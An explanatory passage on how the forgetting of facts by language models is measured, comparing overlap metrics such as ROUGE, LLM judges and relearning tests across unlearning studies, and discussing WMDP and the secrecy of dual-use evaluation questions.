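Ordinary recall makes the model that has lost the fact appear to retain most of it, and the model that still has the fact appear to have lost all of it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) replaces ROUGE-L recall with a measure like the one in the last column. That measure corrects the score in the first row but leaves the second unchanged, because it is still a form of keyword recall.

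In published tests, overlap metrics have given low scores to answers that disclosed the information and high scores to answers that were wrong. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20, although the new answer, "She mainly writes in English", still disclosed the language. In *Revisiting the Past* (2025), an answer with the wrong fact scored highly because its sentence resembled the reference.

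A language-model judge can avoid these errors if its instructions suit the purpose. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) instructs its judge to count a fact as revealed even if the answer also contradicts it. An exam marker might reasonably fail such an answer, but the instruction suits a test of whether knowledge was removed, because the answer still contains the fact.

Judges still make mistakes. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) scored 1,280 answers from attempts to extract deleted facts. Although the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L, the judge found some leaks that had little overlap with the reference. It also wrongly reported leaks in some answers that were plausible but false.

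### Testing the tests of forgetting

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared 12 measures of forgetting. They trained 30 models on TOFU facts, presented in various forms, and another 30 without those facts, then used the AUC to score how well each measure distinguished the two groups.

ROUGE scored 0.79, so it ranked the wrong model higher in about a fifth of pairs. Rewording the questions before applying ROUGE raised the score to 0.89. The highest score, 0.95, came from a measure that compares the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect answers, so it can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output.

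Dorna and colleagues also retrained supposedly unlearned models on the deleted facts. A model that has lost the facts should learn them no faster than one that never had them. They divided the score gained by a model that had never seen the facts by the score gained by the unlearned model, and capped the ratio at 1. The ratio for ROUGE was 0.48, which means that many models that counted as unlearned under ROUGE recovered the facts faster than a model that had never seen them.

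Later comparisons differ on how bad the problem is. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the tests on TOFU and found an AUC of 0.72 for ROUGE and a relearning score of only 0.20. But Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, found that overlap metrics did much better on models that handle images as well as text. BLEU had an AUC of 0.91 and ROUGE-L 0.87, and the two ranked first and second out of 13 measures once the researchers included tests such as relearning. They caution that this performance may depend on how closely the models' answers follow the reference wording.

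These comparisons used questions about personal facts, which usually have short answers. An explanation of a mechanism can be worded in many more ways, so a model that still understood the mechanism would be more likely to score badly.

WMDP comes with texts whose content researchers try to remove from a model's knowledge. A successful method should lower the model's WMDP score towards the 25% expected from guessing. This assumes the model learned the answers from those texts. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer appears somewhere in them. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the computer-security ones, but many matches were coincidental, since a word such as "temperature" can appear in a text that says nothing about the answer. Much of the tested knowledge came from elsewhere, so a model could lose everything in the texts and still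 answer many of the questions.

### Questions that outsiders can't read

Testers often keep dual-use questions secret to keep them out of training data and to avoid publishing a guide to which knowledge matters. Jin and colleagues release scores for individual questions but restrict access to the harmful requests and the models' full replies. Outsiders can recalculate the averages but can't tell whether a low score came from missing knowledge or from a correct answer in unexpected words.

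Secrecy also makes independent tests harder to run. Anyone using Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions as a result.

One compromise is to let a few outsiders see restricted material. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report with access to non-public information and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That review dealt with the automation of research, but a biology expert could check a grader the same way, by reading a sample of answers and publishing only the numbers of false passes and false fails.

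Another option is to write questions about safer substitutes. Meta had experts choose organisms that resemble dangerous ones but pose less risk, and write questions about working with them. Meta keeps these questions private too. A test maker who chose sufficiently harmless substitutes could publish the questions, answers and expert marks together, so that anyone could measure how often a metric is wrong. The error rates might still differ on the secret questions, particularly if a model answers those more vaguely or refuses them more often.
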